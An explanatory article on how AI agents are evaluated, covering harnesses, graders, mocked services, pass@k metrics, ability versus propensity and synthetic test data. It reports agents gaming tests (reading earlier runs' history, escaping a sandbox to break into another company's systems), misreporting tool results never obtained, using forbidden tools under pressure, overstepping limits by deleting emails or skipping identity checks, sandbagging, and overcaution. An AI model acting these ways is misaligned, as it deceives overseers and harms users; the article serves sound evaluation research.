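# Testing an AI agent's ability and its behaviour: when synthetic data, mocked services and restricted access can replace live systems

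## What does a test of an AI agent consist of, and which parts can be replaced?

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it act through tools over many steps. It can look up a record, run a program or send a message, then use the response to choose its next action. Companies use agents to write code, manage calendars and answer customers. To test an agent, developers or outside evaluators give it a task, let it work and score the result. CAISI, the centre for AI standards at the US agency NIST, describes agent evaluations as tests of whether models can solve complex problems, such as debugging software, by using tools over repeated rounds of action and feedback.

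A test of an AI agent needs a task and a way to mark the result, as a chatbot test does, but it also needs something for the agent to act on. This can be a live system, meaning the real service with real data and users, where the agent's actions have effects outside the test. It can also be a substitute, such as invented customer records, a program that responds as a bank's system would, or a language model that plays the customer. How much the choice matters depends partly on whether the tester wants to know what the agent can do at its best or how it acts in ordinary use.

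### The parts of a test

An online shop might use an AI agent to handle refunds. When a customer writes to ask for her money back, the agent reads her orders from the shop's database, applies the refund policy, calls a payment service to return the money, and writes to her with the result. In this example, the policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery and requires a human to approve any refund above €100.

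The model is the language model itself, which takes in text and produces text. The harness is the software around it, which holds the system prompt (the standing instructions, here including the refund policy), the tool definitions and any memory, and runs the loop that carries out the model's requests. The tools are the services the agent can call, here the order database, the payment service and the message system. The data are what those services hold, such as orders, addresses and past refunds. The user is the customer. The grader, which exists only in the test, is the program, person or second language model that scores the record of a run.

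It is hard to separate the model's effect on a score from the harness's. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) moved seven published agent benchmarks onto one common harness and compared the results with the published ones. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the published success rates were 61.2% for GPT-4o and 20.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, two older OpenAI models. Under the common harness, GPT-4o scored 28.7% and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 55.7%. The researchers suggest, based on records of the runs, that GPT-4o's longer outputs delayed its tool calls or broke the expected format. Other conditions may have changed along with the harness, since the published figures come from the benchmark's own reports. The differences are still large enough to justify treating a score as the result of a model, a harness and a setting together.

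### One run, from instruction to score

Before the run, the tester loads the services with a starting state in which a customer's order 1047, a €60 pair of headphones, was delivered 12 days ago. The customer then writes that the headphones are broken and she wants her money back. The harness passes her message to the model with the system prompt and the tool definitions.

The model answers with a tool call, a structured request to read order 1047. The harness runs the call and adds the database's response (item, price, delivery date) to the text that the model receives next. Twelve days is within the limit and €60 is below the threshold, so the model should next call the payment service to refund €60. The service returns a confirmation number and records the refund, so a second request for the same refund should now fail. The model then writes to the customer. The run ends when she has nothing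 more to ask, or when the agent reaches its step limit, which Zhu and colleagues set at 20.

A service's state is the information it keeps between calls. Zhu and colleagues write the change in state as Eₜ₊₁ = δ(Eₜ, aₜ), where Eₜ is the state before a step, aₜ is the agent's action, and δ is the rule that produces the next state from the two. In a live shop, δ is the shop's software, the payment provider's software, and anything else that changes the records between steps, while in a test on substitutes it is whatever the tester has built to replace them.

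The grader has two things to work from. One is the trajectory, the full record of messages, tool calls, responses and final answer. The other is the outcome, the state in which the run leaves the services. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the developer of the Claude models, illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent: the agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The same guide sketches a set of graders for a refund case much like this one:

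- a check of the final state, in which the support ticket must be resolved and the refund processed;
- a check of the tool calls, which must include an identity check, a refund of no more than 100, and a confirmation to the customer;
- a limit of ten turns of conversation;
- a language model that judges, against written criteria, whether the agent showed empathy and explained the result clearly.

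A program can check a final state by comparing it with a correct one. Zhu and colleagues produce the correct state by replaying the benchmark's reference solution from the same starting state as the agent. The software company Sierra uses a similar method for the banking tasks in *𝜏³-Bench*, its successor to τ-bench. An agent succeeds if it has made the right changes to a simulated database, regardless of how well it handled the conversation.

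Graders can be wrong. *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a version of the benchmark hosted at Princeton, keeps only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks. It drops the rest for faults such as wrong answer keys, keys that contradicted the airline's policy, and unclear instructions. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, another benchmark. A researcher found, among other problems, that a grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". The model scored 95% after the test was fixed and run with a less restrictive harness.

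A model's output varies from run to run, so testers repeat each task, and each repetition should start from a clean copy of the state. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier runs. CAISI and other evaluators have found that agents can also use their tools to cheat outright. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for office agents, guards against this by running the agent under an account that cannot open the task files.

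### Which parts testers can replace

A tester can replace a service because the agent never calls it directly. The harness sends each call to an address and returns the response to the model as text, so the tester can keep the tool's definition and send the call somewhere else. Software engineers have long worked this way. In *Test Doubles*, a chapter of Google's book on software engineering, Trenk and Bly call the point where one component can be swapped for another a "seam". The replacement needs only the same interface as the original and the functions that the test requires, according to InformIT's *xUnit Test Patterns*, from Gerard Meszaros's manual on software testing.

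| Part | In the live refund agent | What testers can put in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Real customers' orders and addresses | Invented or generated records; real records with the names removed |
| Tools | The shop's database and the payment provider | A hand-built program; a language model that writes the responses; recorded responses; a test account with the real provider |
| User | The customer | A language model that plays the customer; a paid tester; messages from past conversations |
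| Harness | The shop's own software | A common research harness, for comparing models |
| Model | The thing under test | Nothing |
| Grader | Absent | Added for the test |

Whether to replace the harness depends on the purpose of the test. Anthropic advises that an agent should work in roughly the same way in a test as in production, which is a reason for the shop to keep its own harness. Researchers who want to compare many models instead use the same harness for all of them.

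### Why testers avoid live systems

The most obvious reason to replace live services is that some actions, such as emailing the wrong customer, cannot be undone. Li and colleagues give irreversible changes as a main reason for building ClawsBench on stand-ins for Gmail, Slack and three other services. They cite a case in which an agent lost its safety instructions when the text of a long session was compressed, and then deleted hundreds of emails.

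Testing on the shop's real database also exposes private data. The model receives customers' real names, addresses and purchases, and every run records them in logs that other people may read.

The number of runs a test needs is another reason to replace live services. Li and colleagues ran 7,224 trials for one paper on office agents, and Zhu and colleagues did more than 400,000 runs. Few shops would let an experimenter issue refunds on that scale. Each payment can also carry a fee, which is the reason Trenk and Bly give for keeping a real credit card service out of a test. Many services cap the number of calls a client can make in a given time and reject the rest, so a test that exceeds the cap measures the cap instead of the agent.

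Live systems also make results hard to repeat, because orders arrive, prices change, and a web page that held the answer may disappear. Zhu and colleagues point out that on live-web tasks such changes can look like model failures when the evidence the model needed was unavailable. They address this with an offline mode in which the agent reads fixed copies of pages collected beforehand. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the settings in which researchers train and test agents, lists much the same obstacles to using the real world: cost, safety, privacy and the impossibility of running the same situation twice.

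A stand-in also gives the tester control over how a service behaves. A live payment service fails unpredictably, but the tester can make a stand-in fail on the third call of every run. The tester can then see whether the refund agent tries again, gives up, or falsely tells the customer that the money is on its way.

### What a controlled setting may leave out

However, this control may remove the conditions that make agents fail. In *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop of more than 40 specialists at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. They argue that contained benchmarks cannot replace assessment in the setting where an agent will work, and that strong laboratory results do not guarantee dependable behaviour in practice. They call for controlled pilots and monitored trials with real users, and consider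 current simulations of people poor proxies. *Lost in Simulation*, by Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, supports this view of simulations with its finding that an agent's success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer.

Testing a voice agent only with clean audio can miss a common cause of failure. When Sierra tested three providers' voice systems with clean audio and no interruptions, success rates ranged from 31% to 51%. The range fell to between 26% and 38% when Sierra added accents, background noise, a poor phone line and callers who interrupted. The agents often misheard a name or an email address while confirming the caller's identity, and everything after that step failed. Sierra simulated both conditions, so the comparison does not measure how much results would differ on real calls.

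*ClawEnvKit* (2026), a paper on generating test environments automatically, disputes that the gap is serious. It argues that the interface determines the skills an agent needs: choosing the right tool, filling in the parameters and recovering from errors. An agent that correctly handles a stand-in with the same interface has therefore shown the same capability. The paper concedes two main gaps, that real interfaces change over time and that real logins are more complicated, but argues that neither affects the core skills.

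Much of this disagreement depends on where failures come from. If the refund agent misreads the 30-day rule or puts the wrong amount into a call, a stand-in with the right interface will reveal it. Other failures start outside the agent, as when a payment provider accepts a refund and reverses it the next day, or a customer changes her story halfway through. A test catches those only if somebody thought to build them in. Software testers have the same problem, and InformIT's text recommends that they run at least one test without any stand-in, because every other test examines the software in a different configuration from the one users will get.

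### Stub, mock, fake and sandbox

Agent researchers borrowed their terms for substitutes from software testing. The general term is "test double", named after an actor's stunt double. Software testing also has narrower terms, each with a distinct meaning.

A stub returns answers that the tester has fixed in advance. A stub for the payment service might reply "refund accepted" to every request, whatever the amount. A mock, in the strict sense, checks how the software under test calls it. With a mock payment service, the test might fail unless the agent requests exactly one refund, of €60, for order 1047. A fake is a working but simplified version of the real service. A fake payment service would keep its own small ledger and reject a second refund for the same order. A sandbox is an isolated space in which a program can run and change things without affecting anything outside.

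Even software testers use these words inconsistently. Meszaros's table of conflicting usage, *Mocks, Fakes, Stubs and Dummies*, lists "fake", "stub", "dummy" and "mock" as other authors' names for what he calls a test stub. Trenk and Bly avoid "mocking" as a general term because it has both a broad and a narrow sense.

Agent researchers use "mock" loosely for all of these. In their work, a "mock service" usually means any program written to answer calls as the real service would, without contacting it. The "mock services" in ClawsBench, for example, keep their own databases and change them in response to calls, which makes them fakes in the older vocabulary. "Sandbox" is also used loosely. Zhu and colleagues apply it to the harness and the isolated space together, while the ClawsBench paper lists an earlier project, ToolEmu, as a sandbox emulated by a language model. Payment companies use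 the same word for the test accounts they offer developers. The sandbox's configuration can affect a test's result, and a best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, lists it among the additional concerns that agent tests raise.

### The substitutes, from furthest to nearest

Testers use "fidelity" to mean how closely a stand-in's responses match those of the real service. The substitutes for the refund agent's payment service can be roughly ranked by where their responses come from, as follows.

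1. A stub gives the same fixed answer whatever the agent requests.
2. A simulated tool is a language model that reads the call and writes a plausible response. No payment software runs at all.
3. A hand-built mock service follows rules that a programmer has copied from the real one, and keeps a ledger.
4. A replayed record is a response that the real service once gave, stored and returned when the agent makes a matching call.
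5. Restricted access connects the agent to the provider's own system under limits, such as a test account that moves no money or permission to read past payments but not to make new ones.
6. The live system moves real money to a real customer.

The ranking is rough. A replayed record is authentic, but there is no stored response for a call that nobody has made before, whereas a hand-built service can answer a new request. There is also no settled way to measure how far apart the steps are. In their survey of agent environments, Li and colleagues judge that methods for checking whether an environment is correct are well established, but that the study of fidelity lags behind.

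Data and users can also be more or less realistic. Order records can be invented, generated to match the statistics of real orders, or real with the names removed. The customer can be a language model, a paid tester or an actual buyer. A test can mix these options freely, so one test of the refund agent might use the payment provider's own test account, invented orders and a customer played by a language model.

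## How does measuring ability differ from measuring behaviour?

A shop considering the refund agent needs to know whether it can process a refund correctly and what it will do with thousands of ordinary customers, including those who give the wrong order number or change their minds halfway. A single run can provide evidence on both questions. But testers set up, count and grade ability tests and behaviour tests differently, and a substitute that is good enough for one may not be good enough for the other.

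### Two quantities

Ability is the highest success probability that an agent can reach on a task with good prompting, suitable tools and retries. For a task t,

A(t) = max over h of P(success | t, h),

where h is one way of setting the agent up: a system prompt, a set of tools, a number of attempts. The tester may choose h freely and keeps the best result.

Behaviour is the expected rate of an act over the inputs and conditions of ordinary use. For an act a, such as refunding without the required approval,

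B(a) = average over x from D of P(a | x, h₀),

where x is a situation, D is the mix of situations that arises in ordinary use, and h₀ is the setup that the shop really runs. Here the tester has no free choice, because the deployment fixes both D and h₀.

Ability (A) is a maximum and behaviour (B) is an average, so the same evidence affects their estimates differently. One valid success shows that A is above zero, and repeated success under a single setup raises the lower bound on A, however badly the agent did under other setups. One run barely changes an estimate of B, and even a thousand runs give a precise estimate of the wrong rate if their mix of situations doesn't match ordinary use. An ability test therefore needs a substitute about as hard as the real task, while a behaviour test needs one that reproduces the features of ordinary use that affect what the agent does. The tester may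 not know which features those are.

AI researchers usually call the two quantities capability and propensity. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) use "dangerous capability" evaluations to assess how capable a model is of causing extreme harm, and "alignment" evaluations to assess its propensity to do so. Alignment evaluations look for such things as resistance to being shut down. As a rule of thumb, the paper recommends that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned, and then demand strong evidence about its conduct before releasing it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington policy institute CSIS, points out that either property can occur without the other, since an obedient model may help a criminal and a disobedient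 one may be harmless.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally contrasts what a system can do with what it tends to do. Strictly, a propensity is an underlying tendency that is supposed to explain how often a system does something, whereas behaviour, as defined above, is the rate itself.

Cognitive science has a related distinction, dating to Noam Chomsky in 1965, between competence, which is an underlying capacity, and performance, which is what shows on a given occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates how the two can differ with one student who cheats and passes without knowing the subject, and another who knows it but fails from anxiety. The paper observes that language model researchers watch for the first kind of case but mostly overlook the second. Philosophers Harding and Sharadin try to allow for both. *A Conceptual Framework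 for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports their definition as saying that a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". *Just aware enough* (2026) points out that their account also requires that the success not be a coincidence, which excludes memorised answers and gamed tests.

### One success in eight, or eight out of eight

The difference shows up even in how testers count. Researchers on code generation count a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, and call the chance of this pass@k. Sierra's original τ-bench paper introduced a counterpart, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), which is the chance that all k attempts succeed. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

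pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

If an agent has a p = 0.8 chance of succeeding on each of k = 8 independent attempts at a task, its chance of succeeding at least once (pass@8) is 1 − 0.2⁸, which is above 0.9999, while its chance of succeeding every time (pass^8) is 0.8⁸, or about 0.17.

Testers don't know p, so they estimate pass^k and pass@k from n runs, of which c succeeded. The estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. This is the share of those picks that contain only successes. The estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). With eight successes in ten runs and k = 2, pass^2 is estimated at 28/45, or 0.62, and pass@2 at 44/45, or 0.98. Squaring the success rate would give 0.64 for pass^2, and on average this method overestimates it.

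GPT-4o's published success rate on Sierra's retail tasks was 61% for single attempts, but its pass^8, the chance of solving a task eight times in a row, averaged over tasks, was only about 25%. If every task had a 61% chance of success, pass^8 would be about 2%. The measured figure is higher because the agent nearly always solves some tasks and rarely solves others, and the tasks it nearly always solves account for most of the runs of eight successes. An average success rate therefore cannot be converted into a reliability figure without results for each task.

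Which count is appropriate depends largely on whether someone can discard the failed attempts. A programmer with good unit tests can let an agent write eight versions of a function and keep one that passes, so pass@8 is useful. But when an agent issues refunds, each attempt could send the wrong amount. Even as a measure of ability, pass@k can mislead when k is large. An agent that guesses at random among four options has a pass@16 of 0.99, which is why Harding and Sharadin's conditions of reliability and non-coincidence are needed.

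Both counts measure success on repeated runs of the same task, so neither measures behaviour. But the formula for pass@k can also give the chance that an agent does something bad at least once in k runs. If an agent refunds the wrong customer once in a thousand runs, a tester who makes 50 runs will probably never see it, but a shop that handles 10,000 refunds should expect it about ten times.

### One refund run, scored twice

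Suppose the shop also requires an identity check before any refund. When the customer with the broken headphones writes in, the agent searches the database by surname and opens the order histories of two other customers before it finds hers. It skips the identity check, refunds €60 for order 1047, and tells her the money is on its way.

The run is a success if only its outcome is scored, because the right customer gets the right amount for the right order. Scoring the agent's actions along the way reveals two faults. The agent read two strangers' records, and it paid out without knowing who was asking, so it would have treated an impostor with the order number the same way.

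| What the grader reads | Verdict on this run | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The final answer | Pass: the message reports a €60 refund | A refund that never took place |
| The resulting state | Pass: the ledger shows one refund of €60 for order 1047 | Anything that leaves no trace in the final records, such as reading other customers' orders |
| The trajectory | Fail: no identity check, and two needless look-ups | Faults for which nobody wrote a rule |

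An agent can also score well on behaviour but fail to reach the correct final state. If the payment service is down, a careful agent may check the customer's identity, try the refund twice, and then tell her that it has not gone through and that a colleague will call.

Sierra's τ-bench compares final databases and checks that the agent's messages contain the necessary information. The paper acknowledges that a full score may be necessary but not sufficient for a good run, because the agent might issue a return without the explicit customer confirmation that the policy requires. But the grading is quick, needs no human judgement, and does not penalise an agent for taking an unusual but legitimate route, as checking every step easily can. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls a result reached by breaking the rules a "corrupt success". It proposes scoring runs on four separate axes: what the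 agent achieved, how efficiently it did so, how well it informed and served the user, and whether it followed policy and based its statements on the data it had seen. In its tests of GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral, the last score was unrelated to the other three.

The final state is often enough to score a simple ability test. A behaviour test nearly always needs the trajectory, because the behaviour being tested may not change the final state. An ability test also needs the trajectory when the agent could have cheated, because the final state may be the same whether the agent solved the task or copied the answer.

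### How much the grader changes the result

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, measured how much the choice matters by re-scoring 33,583 trajectories from 13 agents that used simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. The benchmark's stored reference answers were mostly descriptions of the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai". A grader that compares an agent's answer with such a description cannot tell whether the answer gives the temperature the tool returned.

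Gurram replaced this with a validator, a program that uses no language model and checks four things in turn:

- whether the agent called the required tools, in the required order where order matters;
- whether the calls that actually ran had the right parameters;
- whether the changes to the stored records were the correct ones;
- whether the names, dates and numbers in the answer come from the correct tool responses.

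This is possible because the simulated tools mostly behave predictably, so the correct response to a call can be recomputed afterwards. The validator could apply all four checks only to the 20,910 trajectories whose full logs survived. For the rest, it checked only the final answer.

On the same 306 trajectories, Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 63.4% when graded on words shared with the reference and 5.6% when graded by the validator. The model called no tool in 94% of these runs, but its answers passed the word check because they named the right city or event. Across seven models, the rankings from the two methods were nearly uncorrelated. The validator is open to question because Gurram developed its rules while looking at parts of the same data. But where its verdict differed from that of a majority of three human annotators, the correct tool responses supported the validator in 16 of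 18 cases and the humans in none.

He then used the validator to study behaviour, specifically how an agent responds when a call goes wrong without an error message. The software intercepted the agent's first tool call and changed one argument to a wrong but valid value, for example London to Manchester. The agent then received the response for Manchester. It could not have prevented the change, but it could notice the mismatch and call again. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, in which the same model did the same task with and without the change, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Where the altered call ran and no call failed its format check, it rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. It was rare for agents to notice the problem and repeat the call correctly.

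A panel of three language models judged the same pairs by their final answers and put the increase at 2.5 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. The panel had marked most of the answers wrong even without the alteration, which left little room for an increase. However, the judges had only the task descriptions to check the answers against, so the result counts against judging without the correct tool responses. A judge that could read those responses might do much better.

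Some agents also reported results from tools they had never called. The rate ranged from zero for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, an open model. The harness was largely responsible for this apparent dishonesty. It allowed a model to write a tool call and a final answer in one output, took the final answer, and ended the run before the call could execute. Another open model, Qwen2.5-14B, issued tool calls in 61% of runs under this harness and in 93.5% with its built-in tool-call format. Simulation seems to have mattered less. In a separate pilot with four OpenAI models and 80 tasks, invented results appeared in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and in 11.6% with real ones, a difference that chance could explain. All the models are older, and Gurram presents his rates as properties of models in this harness, but the error in the method can recur with any model if the tester reads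 only the final answer.

### Measuring what an agent tends to do

A behaviour test has to give the agent a choice and record which option it takes. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) uses 979 workplace scenarios in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (an AI system copying itself or gathering resources). In each scenario, the agent has a task and two tools that would complete it, one safe and one forbidden. The system prompt names the forbidden tool and describes the damage it would do. Because the tools are nominally equivalent and both easy to use, the choice should reflect the agent's inclinations rather than its skill.

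The test then makes the safe choice harder. Every valid call to the safe tool returns an error, with a note that the service is at fault, not the call. If the agent has still not used the forbidden tool, it receives increasingly urgent messages in up to 12 steps, with the later ones coming from senior executives. There are six kinds of pressure: short deadlines, financial losses, scarce resources, threats to the agent's own continuation, offers of more power, and hints that nobody is checking. Applying all six to every scenario gives 5,874 tasks. A run ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool or the messages run out, and the score is the share of tasks in which the agent used that tool at any point.

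| Model | No pressure messages | Under pressure | Under pressure, forbidden tool renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

The last column shows the results when the forbidden tool had a harmless-sounding name but the warning about it stayed in place. For instance, "force privilege escalation for log access" became "enable direct log access mode". When asked directly whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models answered "no" over 99% of the time, so ignorance of the rule does not explain why they used it. General capability also barely predicted the score, with a correlation of about 0.10.

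Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash are almost level without pressure and far apart with it, so a tester who measured only calm conditions would have called them equally safe. A behaviour rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the test conditions, which are extreme here. The agent can finish the task only by breaking the rule, and it may face up to 156 turns of failure and repeated pressure, in which a single lapse counts. The score therefore resembles pass@k, except that it counts breaking the rule instead of solving the task. It shows how easily an agent gives way, but the 46.9% is not an estimate of how often such agents misuse tools in ordinary work. The models also date from mid-2025 or earlier.

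A further difference between the two quantities is that more ability is always better for getting a task right, while more of a tendency may not be. Too much caution ruins the refund agent as surely as too little, because an agent that passes every €5 refund to a human is no use to the shop. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put this into a formula. The standard model from educational testing gives the chance of success on an item as

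P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a sets how sharply success rises as ability passes difficulty. For a propensity they multiply two such curves:

P(success) = K · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

θ is now the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the ideal band, and K scales the peak to 1. Success is near certain in the middle of the band and falls to about one half at its edges. If u goes to infinity, the tendency can never be too strong, and the formula becomes the one for ability.

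Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A reckless model chooses the $500 gamble, and an over-cautious one chooses the certain $10. The researchers wrote about 250 such questions for each of four tendencies, and kept them easy so that failures would reflect the tendency and not a lack of skill. They used system prompts to push 12 models towards one extreme or the other. For most models, the measured tendency closely matched the one prompted.

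They also tested whether tendencies help to predict results on other questions. A statistical model predicted whether a given language model would answer an item correctly, first from the abilities the item demands, then from those abilities together with the tendencies it calls on. On six existing benchmarks, adding tendencies improved the predictions for 10 of 12 language models when the statistical model had not seen the benchmark before. The gain was small, at 0.019 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it was close to zero on benchmarks the statistical model had already seen. According to the paper's abstract, the combination beats either measure alone, but the results compare it only with abilities. The items were written questions without tools. The researchers expect tendencies to matter more for agents on long tasks, which is plausible, but they have not yet tested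 this.

### Four findings and what follows from them

Suppose a tester runs the refund agent against a mocked payment service with invented customers. The tester may see the agent succeed or fail at the task, and may or may not see it misbehave. Some of these observations support stronger conclusions than others.

Passing a test is evidence of an agent's ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) holds that a success sets a lower bound, because the system can do at least that much. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that passing a single test does not establish a capacity. The two are compatible if the lower bound applies to the task as tested and the doubt applies to anything broader. Success with a stand-in does not show that the agent would succeed with the real service if the stand-in is easier, for instance because it accepts a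 refund request with a missing field that the real provider would reject. The same is true if the agent had met the task in training or had cheated. CSIS describes a case of cheating from July 2026, in which OpenAI models taking a test of hacking skill got out of their isolated environment, broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat. Their score on the intended test would have been weak evidence of their hacking skill, but the break-in was evidence of both great ability and bad conduct, although the test was meant to measure only ability.

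A failure is much weaker evidence about ability than a success. It shows that this setup did not succeed on this stand-in, and it counts against the agent's ability only to the extent that the tester has tried other good setups. Gurram's harness, for example, did not show models the format in which tools expected their parameters. When he added it, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy without altered calls rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. The stand-in may also cause the failure by returning an error that the real service would never give. Real conditions can also be easier than a test, since a live agent may have a colleague to ask or a second route to the same result. To conclude from failures that an agent lacks an ability, a tester needs a record of serious attempts to make it succeed, preferably including tasks of the same kind that it did solve.

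A bad act in a test shows that the agent will do such a thing under at least some conditions. If the act is severe, such as deleting a customer database, one occurrence may be enough to stop a release. But the rate of bad acts in a test does not show how often they will occur in live use. PropensityBench's agents misused tools after their safe option had failed repeatedly, which may seldom happen in ordinary work. Testers can also mistake the cause. If the stand-in wrongly reports that a manager has approved a €300 refund, an agent that then pays it has followed the policy. Similarly, agents that reported results from tools they had not called had often been cut off by the test harness. Before treating a bad act as evidence about the agent, the tester should check that the agent had accurate information and a working alternative, and then see whether the act recurs when the test's unusual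 conditions are removed.

Seeing no bad act is the weakest of the four. If an act has a 1% chance of occurring in each run, there is about a 5% chance that it won't appear in 300 independent runs, so 300 clean runs rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above roughly 1%. A shop with 10,000 refunds a month could still have a hundred bad ones. More runs tighten the bound, but only for the conditions the tester included. If no invented customer pleads or threatens, the runs don't show how the agent treats customers who do. The agent may also have acted differently because it recognised the test, or may never have reached a point where it could do harm.

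Failure in a test is weak evidence that an agent cannot do a task, and a clean record is weak evidence that it will not misbehave, because what did not happen in the test may still happen under other conditions. To show inability, the tester has to search for a setup in which the agent succeeds and find none. To show good conduct, the tester has to sample from ordinary use and, when the misbehaviour would have serious consequences, also search for rare conditions that bring it out.

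### Do the two come apart cleanly?

Every run reflects both ability and behaviour. A model that refuses to write attack code scores zero on a hacking test, even though it may have the skill, and a model that deliberately underperforms also gets a low ability score. Conversely, an agent too inept to do damage can look well behaved.

Gurram's data contain a clear example of the last case. Gemini-2.0-Flash executed no tool in 165 of 175 runs and made up its answers instead, so there was almost never a call to corrupt. In an earlier analysis of the experiment, this made the model appear to reject 95% of the altered arguments.

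The objection holds for single scores, but it shows only that testers need more than one measurement to separate ability from behaviour. Refusal is easier to deal with than deliberate underperformance. Ability is the maximum performance across setups, so a refusal under one prompt is not evidence of inability until the tester has tried setups that avoid it, such as a harmless version of the same task or a model without the training that makes it refuse. But an agent might deliberately underperform under every setup the tester tries, which would make the measured maximum too low. Harding and Sharadin identify this problem with their condition that the system "tries", but the condition does not solve it. Failing easy tasks while solving harder ones of the same kind would be grounds for suspicion, but an agent that deceives consistently might not show this pattern.

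For incompetence, it helps to split the rate of a bad act into two factors:

P(act) = P(reaches the choice) × P(act | reaches the choice).

Suppose agent A reaches the payment step in 20% of runs involving refunds above €100, and pays without the required human approval in half of those. Agent B reaches that step in 95% of runs and skips approval in 10% of those. Their overall rates of unapproved payment are nearly equal, at 10% and 9.5%, but A is much less trustworthy. Sehwag and colleagues address this problem by giving the agent two tools that are equally easy to use and separately scoring whether it can use them. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues address it by keeping their questions easy.

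There is also evidence that ability and behaviour vary independently enough that a ranking of models by one cannot serve as a ranking by the other. PropensityBench found almost no correlation between general capability and the choice of the forbidden tool, and ClawsBench found that models rank differently by success rate than by unsafe-action rate.

The two figures in the refund example are useful for different decisions. A shop that will run agent A as it is should care about the overall rate of 10%, because that is how often customers and accountants will see the fault. A shop that plans to give A a better model or harness should look at the conditional rate of 50%. If an upgrade brought A to the payment step every time and changed nothing else, its unapproved refunds would rise from 10% to 50%, while its success rate on ordinary refunds would also rise.

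## When are synthetic records and simulated users good enough?

Those two rates depend on which orders and customers the agent meets during the test, and testers usually invent both. The shop might generate its orders with a program and have a second language model play the customer. How much it learns about real refunds depends on how it makes these stand-ins and what it wants to know.

### Making the records

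In the simplest method, a programmer writes templates and rules, and a program fills in the names, dates and amounts. To test the 30-day rule, the tester plants a target, such as an order for headphones delivered 12 days ago. The tester then adds near misses, such as the same headphones delivered 31 days ago, an order that the shop has already refunded, and an order from another customer with the same surname. Adding a few thousand ordinary orders makes the agent search for the target.

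In *The Era by Eon Benchmark*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) use a program to generate a whole fictional company. The program starts from the company's industry, size, business model and software, plus a seed. The seed is a number that fixes every random choice, so anyone can generate the same company again. The program creates the staff first, then the customers, then the sales, support tickets and calls that connect them. Each later record refers to an earlier one, so a ticket always comes from a contact at an existing customer. The program also deliberately adds messy data, including duplicate customer records and records that belong to employees who have left. For the company's internal databases, a language model designs the tables once. Ordinary code then adds the rows that answer each question and others that almost qualify. It computes the correct answer from all the finished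 rows, because a filler row may also happen to qualify.

Synthetic records generated as a single finished snapshot contain no history of how the data changed. *SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026), which describes a platform from Google, gives the example of a coffee shop that starts recording customers' milk choices on its third day. That decision leaves behind a frozen copy of the old sales table, a new table with blanks in the milk column for the first two days, and a memo announcing the new menu. The platform produces such traces by placing business events on a virtual calendar and running them in order, including both routine events, like daily sales, and disruptions, like a changed table or a new accounting rule. Because the traces come from the same event, they are consistent about what changed and when. A tester who instead adds errors to a clean database damages one table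 at a time and leaves no memo to explain the damage.

Language models can write text that templates handle badly, such as complaints, emails and doctors' notes. They are worse at generating thousands of records that together resemble a real population. *A Case Study Exploring the Current Landscape of Synthetic Medical Record Generation* (2025) used data from more than 200,000 US intensive-care admissions as its reference and found that commercial models produced reliable records with a few fields, but that the records lost realistic distributions and correlations as the number of fields grew. Generating records in large numbers is also expensive. In *ESL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for health agents, one person's synthetic history took an average of 614 model calls and cost about $74, so histories for 10,000 people would cost about $740,000.

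Some projects use a language model to write the text but not to choose the facts. In *Synthetic Hospital*, Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) took 5,602 exam questions from medical education, extracted the diagnoses and findings, and grouped compatible cases into 1,268 patients with several hospital visits each. A language model then wrote the patients' profiles and timelines. A writing error at that stage can therefore make a chart read oddly, but it doesn't change the answer key.

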